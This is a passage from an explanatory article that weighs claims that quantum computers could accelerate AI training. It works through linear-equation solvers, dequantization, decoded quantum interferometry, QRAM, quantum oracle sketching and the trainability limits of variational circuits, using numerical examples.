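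3. *Inversion.* The computer rotates an extra qubit so that its amplitude for the reading 1 is proportional to 1 divided by the eigenvalue. In the example, this amplitude is ½ for the first part and 1 for the second. The computer then erases the labels and measures the extra qubit. A reading of 1, which has a 62.5% chance here, leaves a state whose amplitudes are proportional to x. After a 0, the computer has to start again.
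4. *Readout.* Measuring this state gives the first position with 90% probability and the second with 10%, in proportion to 0.75² and 0.25². A single measurement reveals neither number, and the minus sign never shows up in these readings.

HHL's running time depends on four quantities: the number of equations N, the sparsity *s* (the largest number of nonzero entries in any row), the condition number κ (the ratio of the most that A stretches any direction to the least), and the acceptable error ε. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (Kammerlander, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as proportional to log(N) κ² s²/ε. The best ordinary methods for sparse equations take about Nκ log(1/ε).

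Suppose there are a billion equations with 10 nonzero entries per row, a condition number of 100 and an acceptable error of 1%. By these formulas, which ignore constant factors, HHL takes about 3 billion steps and the ordinary method 460 billion. If the condition number is 10,000 instead, HHL takes 30 trillion steps and the ordinary method 46 trillion, so the advantage almost disappears. Later quantum methods do much better. The best use the matrix about κ log(1/ε) times, or roughly 46,000 times in the harder example. Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd also gave good evidence that the exponential speedup is real, by showing that a fast ordinary method for all such equations would let ordinary computers efficiently simulate quantum ones.

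### Aaronson's four conditions

*Quantum machine learning* (2017), a review in Nature, described how exponential speedups in linear algebra could carry over to a range of learning algorithms. Two years earlier, in *Read the fine print*, Aaronson had listed four conditions that users of HHL and the learning algorithms based on it must meet to keep the exponential speedup:

1. *The computer must load b quickly, and b should not have a few entries that are far larger than the rest.* In a learning task, b comes from the training data. Loading N stored numbers one at a time takes N steps, which already cancels the exponential speedup. A fast enough QRAM could avoid this, as could a formula that generates the numbers.
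2. *The computer must be able to apply A efficiently.* This is easiest if A has few nonzero entries and the computer can calculate where they are. Equations for heat flow or vibration often meet this condition. Tables of pixels or measurements usually don't.
3. *The condition number must be small.* If two columns of data nearly repeat each other, such as people's height and arm span, κ can be enormous. Statisticians can reduce it by adding a constant to the diagonal of A, but this changes the answer.
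4. *The user must need only a few facts about x.* Reading all N entries takes at least N measurements. That rules out printing the weights of a trained model, but a single prediction might be enough for some purposes.

Kammerlander and colleagues give essentially the same conditions eleven years later. They report some progress on the condition number. Recent methods by Alexander Dalzell and others depend on an "effective" condition number, which is much smaller than κ for some equations. Loading the data and reading out the result remain obstacles.

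The precision that learning requires also limits quantum speedups. A model can't be more accurate than its training data allow. With *n* examples, the statistical error typically shrinks as 1/√n, so a million examples justify an error of about one in a thousand, and a calculation with a larger error would waste some of the data. Simply repeating a quantum measurement to reach an error of ε takes about 1/ε² runs, or a million in this case, and even the best quantum methods need about 1/ε. The running time therefore grows with a power of the number of examples rather than its logarithm. From this, Ciliberto, Rocchetto and colleagues concluded in *Statistical Limits of Supervised Quantum Learning* (2020) that, without further assumptions, quantum algorithms for supervised learning can have at most a polynomial speedup, even if the data are already in quantum form.

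### How Tang removed an exponential speedup

A quantum algorithm offers a large speedup only if no ordinary algorithm can do the same job nearly as fast. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published a quantum algorithm for recommending products, which seemed to be one of the most practical examples of an exponential speedup in machine learning. In 2018 Ewin Tang found an ordinary algorithm fast enough to eliminate that exponential speedup. Finding such an algorithm is called dequantization.

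Tang noticed that the comparison had been unfair. The quantum algorithm started with its data in a convenient quantum state, while ordinary algorithms started with a plain list. In *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, Tang proposes giving the ordinary algorithm an equivalent advantage, called sample and query access. This lets the algorithm look up any entry of a list, get the list's length as a vector, and draw a random position with probability proportional to the square of the entry there. For the list (3, 4, 12), the squares are 9, 16 and 144, so it draws the third position 85% of the time. Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes proportional to these entries would give each position with the same probability. An ordinary computer can provide this access by storing sums of squares in a tree, which takes about log *n* steps to update or sample for a list of *n* entries.

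In the recommendation problem, each row of a large table holds one customer's ratings of every product, and most ratings are missing. The method assumes that a small number *k* of underlying tastes explains most of the table, which mathematicians call having low rank. Tang's algorithm goes roughly like this:

1. Draw a limited number of rows, favouring those with large entries, and then a limited number of columns in the same way.
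2. Find the main patterns in the resulting small table with standard methods.
3. Use further samples to estimate how strongly one customer's row follows each pattern.
4. Combine the patterns in those proportions and draw a product at random, so that products with high predicted ratings are the most likely.

The number of samples needed depends on *k* and the acceptable error, but not on the number of customers or products. Low rank matters because when a few patterns explain the whole table, a modest sample is enough to find them, and the remaining calculation is small. If the table had thousands of equally important patterns, a small sample would miss most of them.

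Tang and others soon dequantized algorithms for finding the main patterns in data (principal component analysis), for clustering, and for solving low-rank linear equations. Tang concludes that quantum machine learning on such data will probably never achieve speedups as large as the one for factoring. A quantum computer could still have a polynomial advantage. Tang's classical algorithms aren't necessarily practical, because their running times include large powers of *k* and of the precision, and their errors are larger than those of standard methods.

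Quantum computers keep their exponential speedup for sparse, high-rank systems of equations and for Fourier sampling, which draws a position from a transformed version of a list. For Fourier sampling, an ordinary computer with sample and query access to the list needs a number of look-ups proportional to the list's length, because every entry affects every result.

Kammerlander and colleagues also describe a quartic quantum speedup for tensor principal component analysis, the problem of detecting a faint pattern that appears only in combinations of three or more variables. The speedup exists only where the pattern is too weak for fast ordinary methods but still strong enough to detect. It doesn't apply to patterns in pairs of variables, which ordinary computers find easily. Nobody has shown that training a large model includes a bottleneck of this kind.

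### Optimization by decoding

Training is a form of optimization, so better quantum optimization might help it. For decades, the main approaches to quantum optimization were Grover-type search and quantum annealing, in which a physical system settles into a low-energy state that represents a solution. According to *Quantum Decoding Algorithms* (2026), annealing has not yet shown a broadly applicable advantage on practical problems.

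The most important recent result is decoded quantum interferometry (DQI), the algorithm behind Spiropulu and Neven's claim that quantum optimization sometimes needs exponentially fewer steps. *Optimization by Decoded Quantum Interferometry* (Jordan, Shutty and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with a kind of curve fitting. Given a list of allowed values at each of *m* points, the task is to find a polynomial with *n* coefficients that takes an allowed value at as many points as possible. All calculations use remainders after division by a prime number, so this differs from fitting curves to scientific measurements.

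DQI uses interference to make good polynomials more likely when the computer measures the result. To set up this interference, it has to correct errors in a coded message. Engineers have studied such codes for decades and have fast decoders for some. If half of all values are allowed and the decoder can correct errors at a fraction *q* of the points, the expected share of successes is ½ + √(q(1 − q)). Without a decoder, the share is 50%, the same as guessing. With ten points per coefficient, a standard decoder can correct errors at 5% of the points, which raises the share to 72%. The best known fast method for an ordinary computer fits one point per coefficient exactly and matches the rest only by chance, which gives 55%.

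Nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't do better on this problem. Kramer and Gil-Fuster (2026) came close in *A provable quantum advantage for approximate optimization via decoded quantum interferometry*, proving that DQI beats every fast ordinary algorithm on a related problem, but only if the ordinary algorithm has to use an oracle to check whether each value is allowed. In their example, no fast ordinary algorithm can reliably exceed 65%. DQI would reach about 86% in such a case, according to the formulas in *Quantum Approximation Complexity of Classical Optimization Problems* (2026).

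DQI might also run on fairly early fault-tolerant machines. Kammerlander and colleagues cite an estimate that it would need 5.72 million Toffoli gates to solve a problem that ordinary computers couldn't. At 170 microseconds per gate, the computation would take about 16 minutes.

But DQI's advantage depends on the problem's algebraic structure. Without that structure, the decoding step is itself extremely hard. Jordan and colleagues tried DQI on a sparse problem that lacked it, then designed a classical solver that did better. Other researchers analysed cases of MaxCut, the problem of dividing a network into two groups with as many links between them as possible, and ruled out an advantage in those cases. A neural network's error has no known algebraic structure of the right kind, since it depends on millions of pages of human writing.

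Another method, the quantum approximate optimization algorithm (QAOA), needs less structure. It alternates between an operation that marks better solutions and one that mixes them, and researchers tune the strength of each. Kammerlander and colleagues report results for a hard logic puzzle with *n* yes-or-no variables. The running time of one of the best ordinary solvers grows as 1.25ⁿ, while that of QAOA combined with a generalized form of Grover's algorithm grows as 1.11ⁿ, slightly better than a quadratic speedup. They cite a break-even time of 15 hours on a machine with about 74 million physical qubits.

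Algorithms for ordinary computers also keep improving. Another quantum method solved some constraint problems in less than the square root of the time brute force takes, but François Le Gall and Suguru Tamaki then found ordinary algorithms that are about as fast. Even a lasting quantum advantage in finding the best solution might do little for AI training, because developers rarely need the lowest possible error on the training data, and a model that reaches it may simply have memorized the data.

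### The operations inside a neural network

A neural network layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights. Every weight can affect the result, so a quantum computer that has to output the exact product must look up a number of weights proportional to the size of the table, which rules out a large speedup. A quantum computer can sometimes apply the table to a quantum state much faster, but each layer also applies a nonlinear function. Because quantum operations are linear, applying that function to the state's amplitudes takes extra work and may fail, and the next layer needs the result.

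A quantum computer would save almost no computation in finding the slopes, because backpropagation already gets all of them with only as much computation as a few evaluations of the function. In 2005 Stephen Jordan, who later led the work on DQI, showed that a quantum computer can estimate the slopes of a smooth function in all directions with a single query. That is a large saving over the simplest ordinary method, which needs one evaluation per weight, or a billion for a billion weights, but not over backpropagation.

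A training program also averages the slopes over a batch of examples. A quantum computer can estimate the average of a single number with quadratically fewer samples than a classical computer needs. Stefan Heinrich proved that this advantage disappears for a list of numbers if there are fewer samples than numbers in the list. Large models have billions of weights, each with its own slope, and usually far fewer examples in a batch.

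Grover's algorithm fits best where a reasoning model makes many attempts at a problem and a program checks the answers. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, an ordinary computer needs about 10,000 attempts, while a quantum computer needs about 80 rounds of Grover's algorithm. But each round runs the model twice in superposition, once forwards and once in reverse. For a model with a billion weights and answers of 1,000 tokens, each run takes about a trillion multiplications. The hypothetical quantum computer described by Hoefler and colleagues performs 10,500 multiplications a second, so the 80 rounds would take nearly 500 years. One A100 GPU at its peak speed would finish all 10,000 attempts in under a minute.

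The table lists the best known quantum speedup for each operation.

| Operation | Best known quantum speedup | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying inputs by weights | None of any size for an exact, written-out result; up to exponential if the result can stay in a quantum state | The weights must have a structure that the computer can apply quickly, and the nonlinear rules must not cancel the gain |
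| Comparing each token with all the others (attention) | From about n² comparisons to n^1.5 for *n* tokens | Only a few other tokens matter to each token, and the text is long enough to pass the break-even point |
| Computing the slopes | One query instead of one evaluation per weight | Almost no gain over backpropagation |
| Averaging slopes over a batch | Quadratic | The batch must contain more examples than the model has weights |
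| Solving linear equations, as some advanced training methods do | Exponential | Aaronson's four conditions |
| Finding the main patterns in data | Polynomial if a few patterns dominate, since Tang's work | The data must already be in a form that allows quick sampling |
| Searching for good settings or a correct answer | Quadratic | No better method than trial and error exists, and the run is long enough to pass the break-even point |
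| Optimizing discrete choices | Possibly exponential with DQI | The problem must have a suitable algebraic structure, which nobody has found in neural-network training |

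## Getting large datasets into a quantum computer and answers out

The third premise of the convergence argument is that quantum computers can take in large datasets without losing their speedup. HHL and most learning algorithms based on it start from data already in superposition, whereas real data arrive one item at a time. QRAM would put the data into superposition, but it would need hardware as large as the dataset. Quantum oracle sketching, a method from April 2026, needs very few qubits but a great many data samples.

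### Why a million amplitudes do not hold a million bits

Holevo's bound limits what anyone can retrieve from *n* qubits to *n* bits, unless the sender and the reader already share entangled qubits. For example, twenty qubits have 1,048,576 amplitudes, and an engineer could write one bit into the sign of each, with plus for 0 and minus for 1. But nobody could read all those bits back, and a reader without shared entanglement could retrieve at most 20 bits.

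A closely related limit has a short proof. Suppose someone encodes one of K equally likely messages in *n* qubits, and a reader measures the qubits to guess which message it was. Any measurement divides the 2ⁿ dimensions of the qubits' state space among the possible answers, and the chance of identifying a given message correctly is at most that message's share. The shares add up to 2ⁿ, so the average chance of success is at most 2ⁿ/K. For a million-bit message encoded in 20 qubits, the reader can do no better than someone who knows 20 of the bits and guesses the rest.

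The amplitudes can still help a reader who wants only one fact, even if the reader chooses the question after the data are gone. Suppose the data are the four bits 0, 1, 1, 0, which give the amplitudes ½, −½, −½ and ½. The reader then divides the four positions into two pairs and asks whether the bits in one of the pairs, no matter which, are the same. A suitable measurement picks a pair at random and compares the signs of its amplitudes. The result is always "different" if the pairs are 1–2 and 3–4, and always "same" if they are 1–4 and 2–3.

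A state of 20 qubits can encode a million bits, but measurement destroys the state, so each copy gives only one comparison between the two bits of a pair. An ordinary computer that doesn't know the pairs in advance has to keep on the order of √N of the N bits, or about a thousand in this case, to have a good chance of holding both bits of at least one pair. Computer scientists call this problem Hidden Matching. *Four Ways to Stream* (Voronova, 2026) explains that many known memory advantages of quantum computers depend on it.

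### Loading the data

Loading data also takes time. Each quantum operation has only a fixed number of settings, so a circuit that can represent any list of N bits needs at least roughly N operations. A million arbitrary bits therefore take about a million operations to load, even though the result occupies only 20 qubits. Data generated by a formula could be loaded with fewer operations, but human writing and photographs don't follow one.

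A quantum computer usually has to load its data again for every run, because it can't copy an unknown quantum state and measuring the state destroys it. An ordinary computer also has to read its data, but it can then store and reuse them.

### QRAM and the computer needed to control it

QRAM would carry out the loading steps in parallel. The user gives it a superposition of addresses, and it returns each address together with the item stored there. With the four bits above, an equal superposition of the addresses 1 to 4 becomes ½(|1⟩|0⟩ + |2⟩|1⟩ + |3⟩|1⟩ + |4⟩|0⟩). The best-known design, the bucket brigade, stores the items at the ends of a branching tree. A quantum router at each fork sends the signal left or right according to one bit of the address.

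A tree with a million items has only 20 levels, so a query could be quick. *Quantum Data Center* (2023), which is optimistic about such devices, estimates that a query over N items needs about log N layers of operations on N qubits. But the 15 trillion tokens that Meta used to train Llama 3 would need about 15 trillion routers. At 1,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, those routers would require at least 15 quadrillion physical qubits, for data that fit on a few hard drives.

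*QRAM* (Jaques and Rattew, 2023) reviews the arguments for and against building such a memory. Most quantum hardware is active, meaning that outside electronics trigger and correct every operation. An ordinary memory chip can send a signal down the one path to the requested item, but a QRAM query in superposition involves every address at once, so the electronics must act on the whole memory each time. The work per query therefore grows in proportion to N, even if most of it happens in parallel.

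Those electronics would themselves be a huge parallel computer, which could often solve the problem without any qubits. Grover's algorithm, for example, needs about 800 queries to search a million items. If every memory cell has its own small control processor, the processors can all test their items at once and pass the result up the tree in about 20 steps, which takes roughly as long as a single QRAM query. Jaques and Rattew find by the same reasoning that the exponential speedup for linear equations becomes polynomial at best, with some exceptions that depend on the hardware. *From Bits to Qubits* (2026) adds that an ordinary algorithm could use the energy and error-decoding processors that a QRAM would require.

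A passive QRAM would avoid this objection. Once a query had started, the signal would travel through the device without outside control, as light travels through lenses. But this would rule out active error correction, so every component would have to be almost free of noise. The device would also act on physical qubits, while the rest of the computer works with logical ones, and moving information between the two could destroy the superposition. Jaques and Rattew conclude that passive QRAM that uses few resources is unlikely to work at large scale with existing designs. They think smaller tables are useful, for example in chemistry, where looking up numbers already calculated by an ordinary computer can save more work than it adds.

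A quantum computer can also go through the N stored items one after another without special hardware. This takes few qubits, but every query needs about N steps, and an ordinary memory still has to hold all the data.

### How small rotations add up to an oracle query

Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data*, found a way to avoid storing the dataset. The team includes Neven and other researchers from Google, Caltech and MIT. In their simplest case, the data are a table *f* that assigns 0 or 1 to each of N positions. Samples arrive in random order, each giving a position *x* and its value *f*(*x*). The computer must perform an oracle query that reverses the sign of the amplitude at every position where the value is 1.

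Amplitudes are complex numbers, so reversing a sign is the same as rotating the amplitude by 180 degrees. Quantum oracle sketching does this a little at a time:

1. A sample (*x*, *f*(*x*)) arrives.
2. If *f*(*x*) = 1, the computer rotates the amplitude at position *x* by 180° × N/M, where M is the planned number of samples. It leaves all the other amplitudes alone.
3. The computer discards the sample and waits for the next one.

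With M samples and N positions, each position comes up about M/N times, so the rotations add up to about 180 degrees wherever the value is 1. With four positions and 400 samples, each rotation is 1.8 degrees and each position comes up about 100 times. The count typically differs from 100 by about 9, so the total rotation is off by about 16 degrees. With 40,000 samples, it is typically off by about 1.6 degrees.

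These errors partly cancel because they are as likely to be positive as negative. An error of 16 degrees reduces the amplitude, averaged over both directions, by only about 4%, and an error a tenth as large has a hundredth of that effect. The error in the query therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/M, and the computer needs about N/ε samples for an error of ε.

The randomness doesn't destroy the superposition because each of Zhao and colleagues' rotations affects only one position, so errors at different positions don't build on one another. For random rotations in general, the error grows to about N²/M, so a single query would need about N² samples, which would cancel any advantage.

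Useful algorithms make many queries, and the errors add up. To keep the total error within ε, an algorithm that makes Q queries needs each one to be accurate to ε/Q. That takes about NQ/ε samples per query, or about NQ²/ε in total. Zhao and colleagues prove that no method of building queries from random samples can do better in general.

The factor Q² cancels any quadratic speedup. Grover's algorithm makes about √N queries to search N items, so it would need around N² samples, or a trillion for a million items. An ordinary computer would need about 14 million random samples, on average, to collect every item.

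The method also works with noisy and correlated data. If the source repeats each sample R times, the computer needs R times as many samples. With further steps, the computer can turn the samples into the quantum vectors and matrices that algorithms like HHL require.

### Reading out a prediction

Holevo's bound also limits how much information can be read out of a quantum computer. Zhao and colleagues study linear classification, among other tasks. A linear classifier gives each of D features, such as a word that may appear in a film review, a positive or negative weight. It adds up the weights of the features present, and a positive total means the review is favourable. A prediction requires only the sign of this total, so the quantum computer doesn't have to output all D weights.

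The quantum computer finds this sign by interference. It uses an extra qubit to create a superposition of two states, one holding the classifier's weights and the other representing the review. If the overlap between them is *r*, measuring the extra qubit gives 0 with probability (1 + *r*)/2. This probability is 55% for an overlap of 0.1 and 45% for an overlap of −0.1, so a few hundred repetitions can tell them apart. Finding the sign of an overlap of 0.0001 takes on the order of 100 million repetitions.

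Zhao and colleagues use classical shadows, a method from 2020, to avoid running the quantum computer again for each new review. The computer prepares the same state many times, measures it in a randomly chosen way each time, and saves the results. An ordinary program can later combine these records to estimate many properties of the state, including ones chosen after the measurements. Zhao and colleagues adapted the method to preserve signs. The final model is an ordinary file whose size grows only with a power of log D. It can classify any number of new reviews, provided that each contains only a few of the features.

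### Why an ordinary computer needs more memory

Zhao and colleagues also prove that some datasets force an ordinary computer to use far more memory. They construct a task in which each useful piece of information lies scattered across blocks of N noisy samples, so that a computer has to combine what it saw in one block with what it sees in the next. With S bits of memory, it can carry at most S bits from one block to the next. M samples make M/N blocks, so it can gather at most about S × M/N bits in total. If an ordinary algorithm needs Q_C queries to solve the task, the computer has to gather about that many bits. Up to a constant factor, this gives:

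M × S ≥ N × Q_C

The quantum computer uses about NQ² samples. An ordinary computer with the same number of samples therefore needs at least about Q_C/Q² bits of memory. If the quantum algorithm makes ten queries (Q) and an ordinary one makes a million (Q_C), the minimum is about 10,000 bits. With a quadratic speedup, Q_C is about Q² and there is no advantage. Zhao and colleagues use the Forrelation problem, which involves determining whether one list of signs resembles the Fourier transform of another. For the general form of this problem, a quantum computer needs only a fixed number of queries, while an ordinary one needs almost N.

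The case for a quantum advantage in factoring assumes, without proof, that ordinary computers can't factor quickly. This proof needs no such assumption because it relies on a limit to how much information a memory can carry, however fast the processor is. If the data change over time while the rule behind them stays the same, an ordinary computer with too little memory also needs vastly more samples. But the proof applies to specially constructed datasets. Real data such as film reviews could be much easier to summarize in a small memory, and only tests can show whether they are.

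### Tests on film reviews and blood cells

Zhao and colleagues used four public datasets to compare numerically how much memory different methods need to classify items and to find the first principal component, the direction in which the data vary most. One dataset contains reviews from the Internet Movie Database, and another records which genes are active in about 68,000 individual blood cells (single-cell RNA sequencing).

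To classify one new item, quantum oracle sketching needs this many logical qubits:

2⌈log₂(N + 2D)⌉ + ⌈log₂(s + 1)⌉ + 4

Here N is the number of items, D is the number of features, *s* is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row or column of the data table, and the brackets mean rounding up. Suppose a table has 50,000 reviews and 100,000 different words, and the most common word appears in 30,000 reviews. The formula gives 36 + 15 + 4 = 55 qubits. All four real datasets needed fewer than 60.

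Methods that store every nonzero entry, including standard sparse-matrix algorithms and quantum algorithms with QRAM, needed about a million times more memory for the same performance. Streaming algorithms, which discard each sample and keep only a list of weights, needed about ten thousand times more. Most save memory by randomly merging features into fewer groups, which makes them less accurate. Zhao and colleagues also tried two algorithms that identify the most important features as they learn. The better one was up to 7 percentage points more accurate than simple merging at medium memory sizes, but hardly better at the largest. Every streaming algorithm still had to store more than 10,000 numbers to match the quantum method on film reviews.

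The researchers ran these tests without a quantum computer. They didn't simulate the full quantum circuits either, because ordinary computers can't simulate such long circuits on 60 qubits. Their proofs showed that the quantum algorithm reaches the exact solution given enough samples, so they calculated that solution on ordinary computers and counted the qubits the algorithm would need. They also allowed every method as many samples and as much time as it needed.

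The comparison counts one logical qubit as one stored number. A number usually takes up four bytes of cheap memory, whereas a logical qubit may require a thousand physical qubits. A million times 60 numbers takes up 240 megabytes, which any recent phone can hold. The savings are real, but an ordinary computer has more than enough memory for these datasets.

### How long the samples would take

The formula NQ²/ε also gives a rough running time. If N is 10⁶, Q is 100 and ε is 0.1, the computer needs 10⁶ × 100² / 0.1 = 10¹¹ samples, ignoring constant factors. At one millisecond per sample, this takes about three years, and the quantum state has to survive the whole time. Each run ends with a single measurement, and most predictions need many measurements.

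A millisecond is a reasonable guess. Rotating one amplitude among a million takes around 20 Toffoli gates, or about 3 milliseconds on the superconducting hardware that Babbush and colleagues assumed in 2020. Constant factors could make the run much longer. *Exponential Quantum Memory Advantage for Late-Graph Smoothness and Spectral Estimation* (Gülbahar, 2026) gives a guarantee for a single query that requires 2π²N/ε samples, about 20 times more than the simple formula. With that many samples, the run would take about sixty years instead of three, although the method may need fewer in practice. An ordinary computer could store the same million bits in 125 kilobytes.

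Zhao and colleagues accept that their advantage is in memory. They write that ordinary computers with enough memory for the data have a similar running time in theory and may be faster in practice, because ordinary gates are faster. They naively estimate that with overlaps around 0.0001, the quantum computer would have to go through the data on the order of 100 million times more often than an ordinary streaming algorithm.

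They warn that such estimates could mislead, since a classifier can be right even when the state it uses is inaccurate. They make no claim about how many samples real datasets would need. They also see room for improvement, because the order of most rotations doesn't matter and a larger quantum computer could do many of them at once.

### A practical test on DNA

Markidis (2026), in *Practical Considerations for Processing Massive Classical Data via Quantum Oracle Sketching*, tested whether a rough approximation is good enough. The test used 32 artificial DNA sequences made by mutating four parent sequences. For each one, a simulated quantum computer had to find another sequence from the same parent by comparing how often each four-letter fragment occurred.

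The sequences contained 16,288 fragments in total. With one query and 8,192 random samples, the method found a relative 99% of the time. With eight queries, it needed only 2,048 samples per query to succeed more than 98% of the time, although the similarity scores were still inexact. The error grew roughly in proportion to Q²/M, as the theory predicts. These results support Zhao and colleagues' point that worst-case estimates can be too pessimistic, but only for a small and easy task.

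The circuits were still far too long for existing quantum computers. For an even smaller set of eight sequences on nine qubits, 1,024 samples produced a circuit of more than a million successive steps. Combining rotations at the same position reduced this to about 418,000 steps with one query, but only to 962,000 with eight. These figures come to about a thousand two-qubit gates per sample, which is a lot for nine qubits, so better compilers could probably shorten the circuits considerably.

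Most of today's quantum computers run finished circuits in batches and can't take in new data during a calculation. Markidis therefore had an ordinary computer turn the samples into a circuit beforehand. This version loses the memory advantage, because the ordinary computer has to store the circuit. The original method needs a quantum computer that can keep its state throughout the stream and respond to each new sample as it arrives.

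### Where a small quantum memory helps

The advantage can depend on the order in which data arrive. Voronova studied a version of Hidden Matching in which the *N* bits arrive mixed with *m* requests to compare two of them. In random order, the number of qubits needed grows only as log *N* × log *m*, while an ordinary computer needs about √*N* bits. But if all the data arrive before the requests, a quantum computer needs about *m* qubits, because answering a request uses up a quantum state and the computer can't build another without new data. With a trillion bits and a million requests, it would need on the order of a million qubits and lose its exponential advantage.

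For some problems, quantum memory doesn't help, whatever order the data arrive in. One such problem is deciding whether a large network contains loops of a certain length or loops twice as long. Voronova proved that the memory required grows in proportion to the size of the network, whether the memory is quantum or not. Adam Bouland and colleagues, working at the same time, proved that quantum memory can have an exponential advantage even when data arrive in random order, though their result assumes that the data themselves are random.

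Gülbahar applied quantum oracle sketching to sensor networks. N sensors report their readings and then erase them. The computer learns which sensors are neighbours only afterwards, and must then decide whether neighbouring sensors mostly agree. The number of qubits needed grows with log N, while an ordinary computer needs at least about √N bits. But if an ordinary computer has the map of neighbours before the readings arrive, it needs only around log N bits, because it can follow just a few neighbouring pairs.

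Gülbahar doesn't claim any near-term benefit, which makes sense given what the method needs for a million sensors. The hardest cases in the paper need 112 separate quantum registers to keep errors below 5%. Each register needs 20 qubits just to identify a sensor, for a total of 2,240 logical qubits. An ordinary method needs roughly √N log N bits for N sensors, ignoring constant factors, which is about 2.5 kilobytes for a million.

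### Whether memory holds back general AI

Zhao and colleagues argue that memory has become a more critical bottleneck than computing speed. They cite an estimate that large language models have grown 410-fold every two years while memory capacity has only doubled. AI systems do face a serious shortage of the fast memory that holds a model's weights. Quantum oracle sketching saves a different kind of memory, the kind needed to summarize a stream of data without storing it.

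It would be a very poor replacement for fast memory. If it gave a quantum computer access to the billion weights of a small language model, a single query with an error of 0.1 would take about ten billion samples, or nearly four months at a millisecond each. An A100 graphics processor can hold the same weights in two gigabytes and read all of them in about a millisecond.

Zhao and colleagues also studied tasks much simpler than language modelling: linear classification, finding principal components and solving systems of linear equations. A language model needs many nonlinear layers. In *Unleashing the Advantage of Quantum AI*, a Quantum Frontiers blog post about the paper, the first author acknowledges that the results don't yet imply any immediate use for large language models. The post compares quantum AI today to machine learning before deep learning, when researchers relied on statistical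 proofs because they couldn't run large experiments. The comparison may prove right, but a similar breakthrough is not guaranteed.

The post's most dramatic claim is that 300 logical qubits could outperform an ordinary computer made from every atom in the observable universe. But according to the post, seeing this advantage would require a dataset and a running time on the same scale.

Processing data from scientific instruments such as the Large Hadron Collider is a more realistic use, but the data arrive very fast. According to Quantum Frontiers, the collider produces petabytes an hour. One petabyte an hour is about 280 gigabytes a second, but a quantum computer that needs a millisecond per sample can take in only a thousand samples a second. It would have to ignore nearly all the data, as physicists do now, unless it became much faster or many computers shared the work.

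If LeCun is right about what language models lack, general AI might also have to learn from far more than text, such as years of video. Storing the video would still be a minor problem, because a camera that records one megabyte a second produces about 32 terabytes a year, which fits on a few hard drives. Developers would need enough computation to process the video and a method that could learn from it, and quantum oracle sketching provides neither.

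## Trainable quantum circuits compared with ordinary models

Quantum computers could also help machine learning by providing a new kind of model, the trainable quantum circuit. Such a circuit replaces a neural network or adds a part to it, rather than speeding up the network's calculations. These circuits can run on today's small quantum computers, and they need no QRAM because each example enters as a short list of numbers. To be worth using, they would have to learn better than ordinary models, or do as well with fewer weights, less time or less energy.

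### How the circuit learns

Training repeats four steps:

1. *Encoding.* The computer sets every qubit to |0⟩ and rotates it by an angle that depends on the input.
2. *Adjustable gates.* It rotates the qubits again, by angles that serve as the model's settings, and applies gates that entangle them.
3. *Measurement.* It measures one or more qubits, repeats the whole circuit many times, and averages the results to get the model's output.
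4. *Update.* An ordinary computer compares the output with the right answer and changes the settings.

A single qubit can show this. Rotating it from |0⟩ by an angle φ gives it the amplitudes cos(φ/2) and sin(φ/2). Suppose the input and the adjustable setting are both 30 degrees, so the total rotation is 60 degrees. A measurement then gives 0 in 75% of runs. If a 0 counts as +1 and a 1 as −1, the average result is 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees. If the right answer is −1, the squared error is 2.25. Raising the setting by 15 degrees lowers the average to 0.26 and the squared error to 1.58.

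### What each slope costs

The training program uses the slope of the output to determine which way to change a setting, and usually calculates it with the parameter-shift rule. For most common gates, the output follows a sine wave as one setting changes. The exact slope is then half the difference between the outputs with the setting 90 degrees higher and 90 degrees lower. In the example, these outputs are cos 150° = −0.87 and cos(−30°) = 0.87, so the slope is −0.87 per radian.

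Finding the slope for each setting takes two circuits, and each circuit must be run many times because each measurement is random. Estimating an average to within 0.01 takes up to about 10,000 runs. For a circuit with 1,000 settings, finding all the slopes for one example therefore takes 2,000 circuits and up to about 20 million runs. At a millisecond per run, 20 million runs take more than five hours. Training can work with much rougher slopes, which take far fewer runs, but the number of circuits still grows with the number of settings. Backpropagation needs only a few evaluations for any number of weights.

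Backpropagation is efficient because it stores each layer's intermediate results and reuses them. A quantum computer can't save its intermediate states this way. In 2023 Amira Abbas and colleagues proved that quantum models can't match backpropagation's efficiency unless the computer can work on several copies of a state at once. They also found a method that uses several copies and needs few quantum operations but a lot of ordinary computation. Jordan's method for finding all slopes with one query doesn't avoid the problem, because building a sufficiently precise query requires using the circuit many times.

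### Barren plateaus

The slopes can also be too small to measure. In 2018 a Google group including Babbush and Neven showed that when a deep circuit's settings start at random, the variance of its slopes shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. Researchers call such a flat training landscape a barren plateau.

Suppose the variance of the slope is 2⁻ⁿ for *n* qubits. At 50 qubits, a typical slope is about 2⁻²⁵, or 3 × 10⁻⁸. The error of an average over R runs is about 1/√R, so the computer needs about 2⁵⁰ runs, or 10¹⁵, to tell whether the slope is positive or negative. At a microsecond per run, that would take about 36 years for one slope. At 10 qubits it takes only about a thousand runs, so small experiments can work well without showing whether larger ones would.

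The cause is the enormous number of dimensions, as Cerezo, Larocca and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does provable absence of barren plateaus imply classical simulability?* The output depends on how well the circuit's state lines up with the quantity the computer measures. Two random arrows in three dimensions usually line up to some extent, but in a million dimensions their typical overlap is only 0.001. A circuit without special structure spreads its state across exponentially many dimensions.

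Gradients can shrink in ordinary neural networks too. But an ordinary computer can store a number like 3 × 10⁻⁸ accurately and multiply it by a large factor, while a quantum computer has to estimate it from measurements whose randomness can hide such a small value.

### Why circuits that train well are often easy to simulate

Researchers have found many ways to avoid barren plateaus, and most restrict the circuit. One simple way is to use few layers and measure only one qubit. If each layer connects only neighbouring qubits, then after L layers at most 2L qubits can affect that measurement. In a circuit with 100 qubits and five layers, the result depends on just ten qubits. The slopes stay large enough to measure, but an ordinary computer can ignore the other 90 qubits and simulate the ten with 1,024 amplitudes. Measuring all 100 qubits together would prevent this simulation but bring back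 the barren plateau.

Cerezo and colleagues argue that this trade-off is common. They examined eleven widely used families of circuits that are proven to have no plateau. In every case, the part of the calculation that mattered took place in a small space, which the proof helped them find. An ordinary computer could then calculate the output in polynomial time. For some inputs, a quantum computer first has to measure the starting state, but it can do this once, before training begins. After that, the trainable circuit doesn't need to run on quantum hardware.

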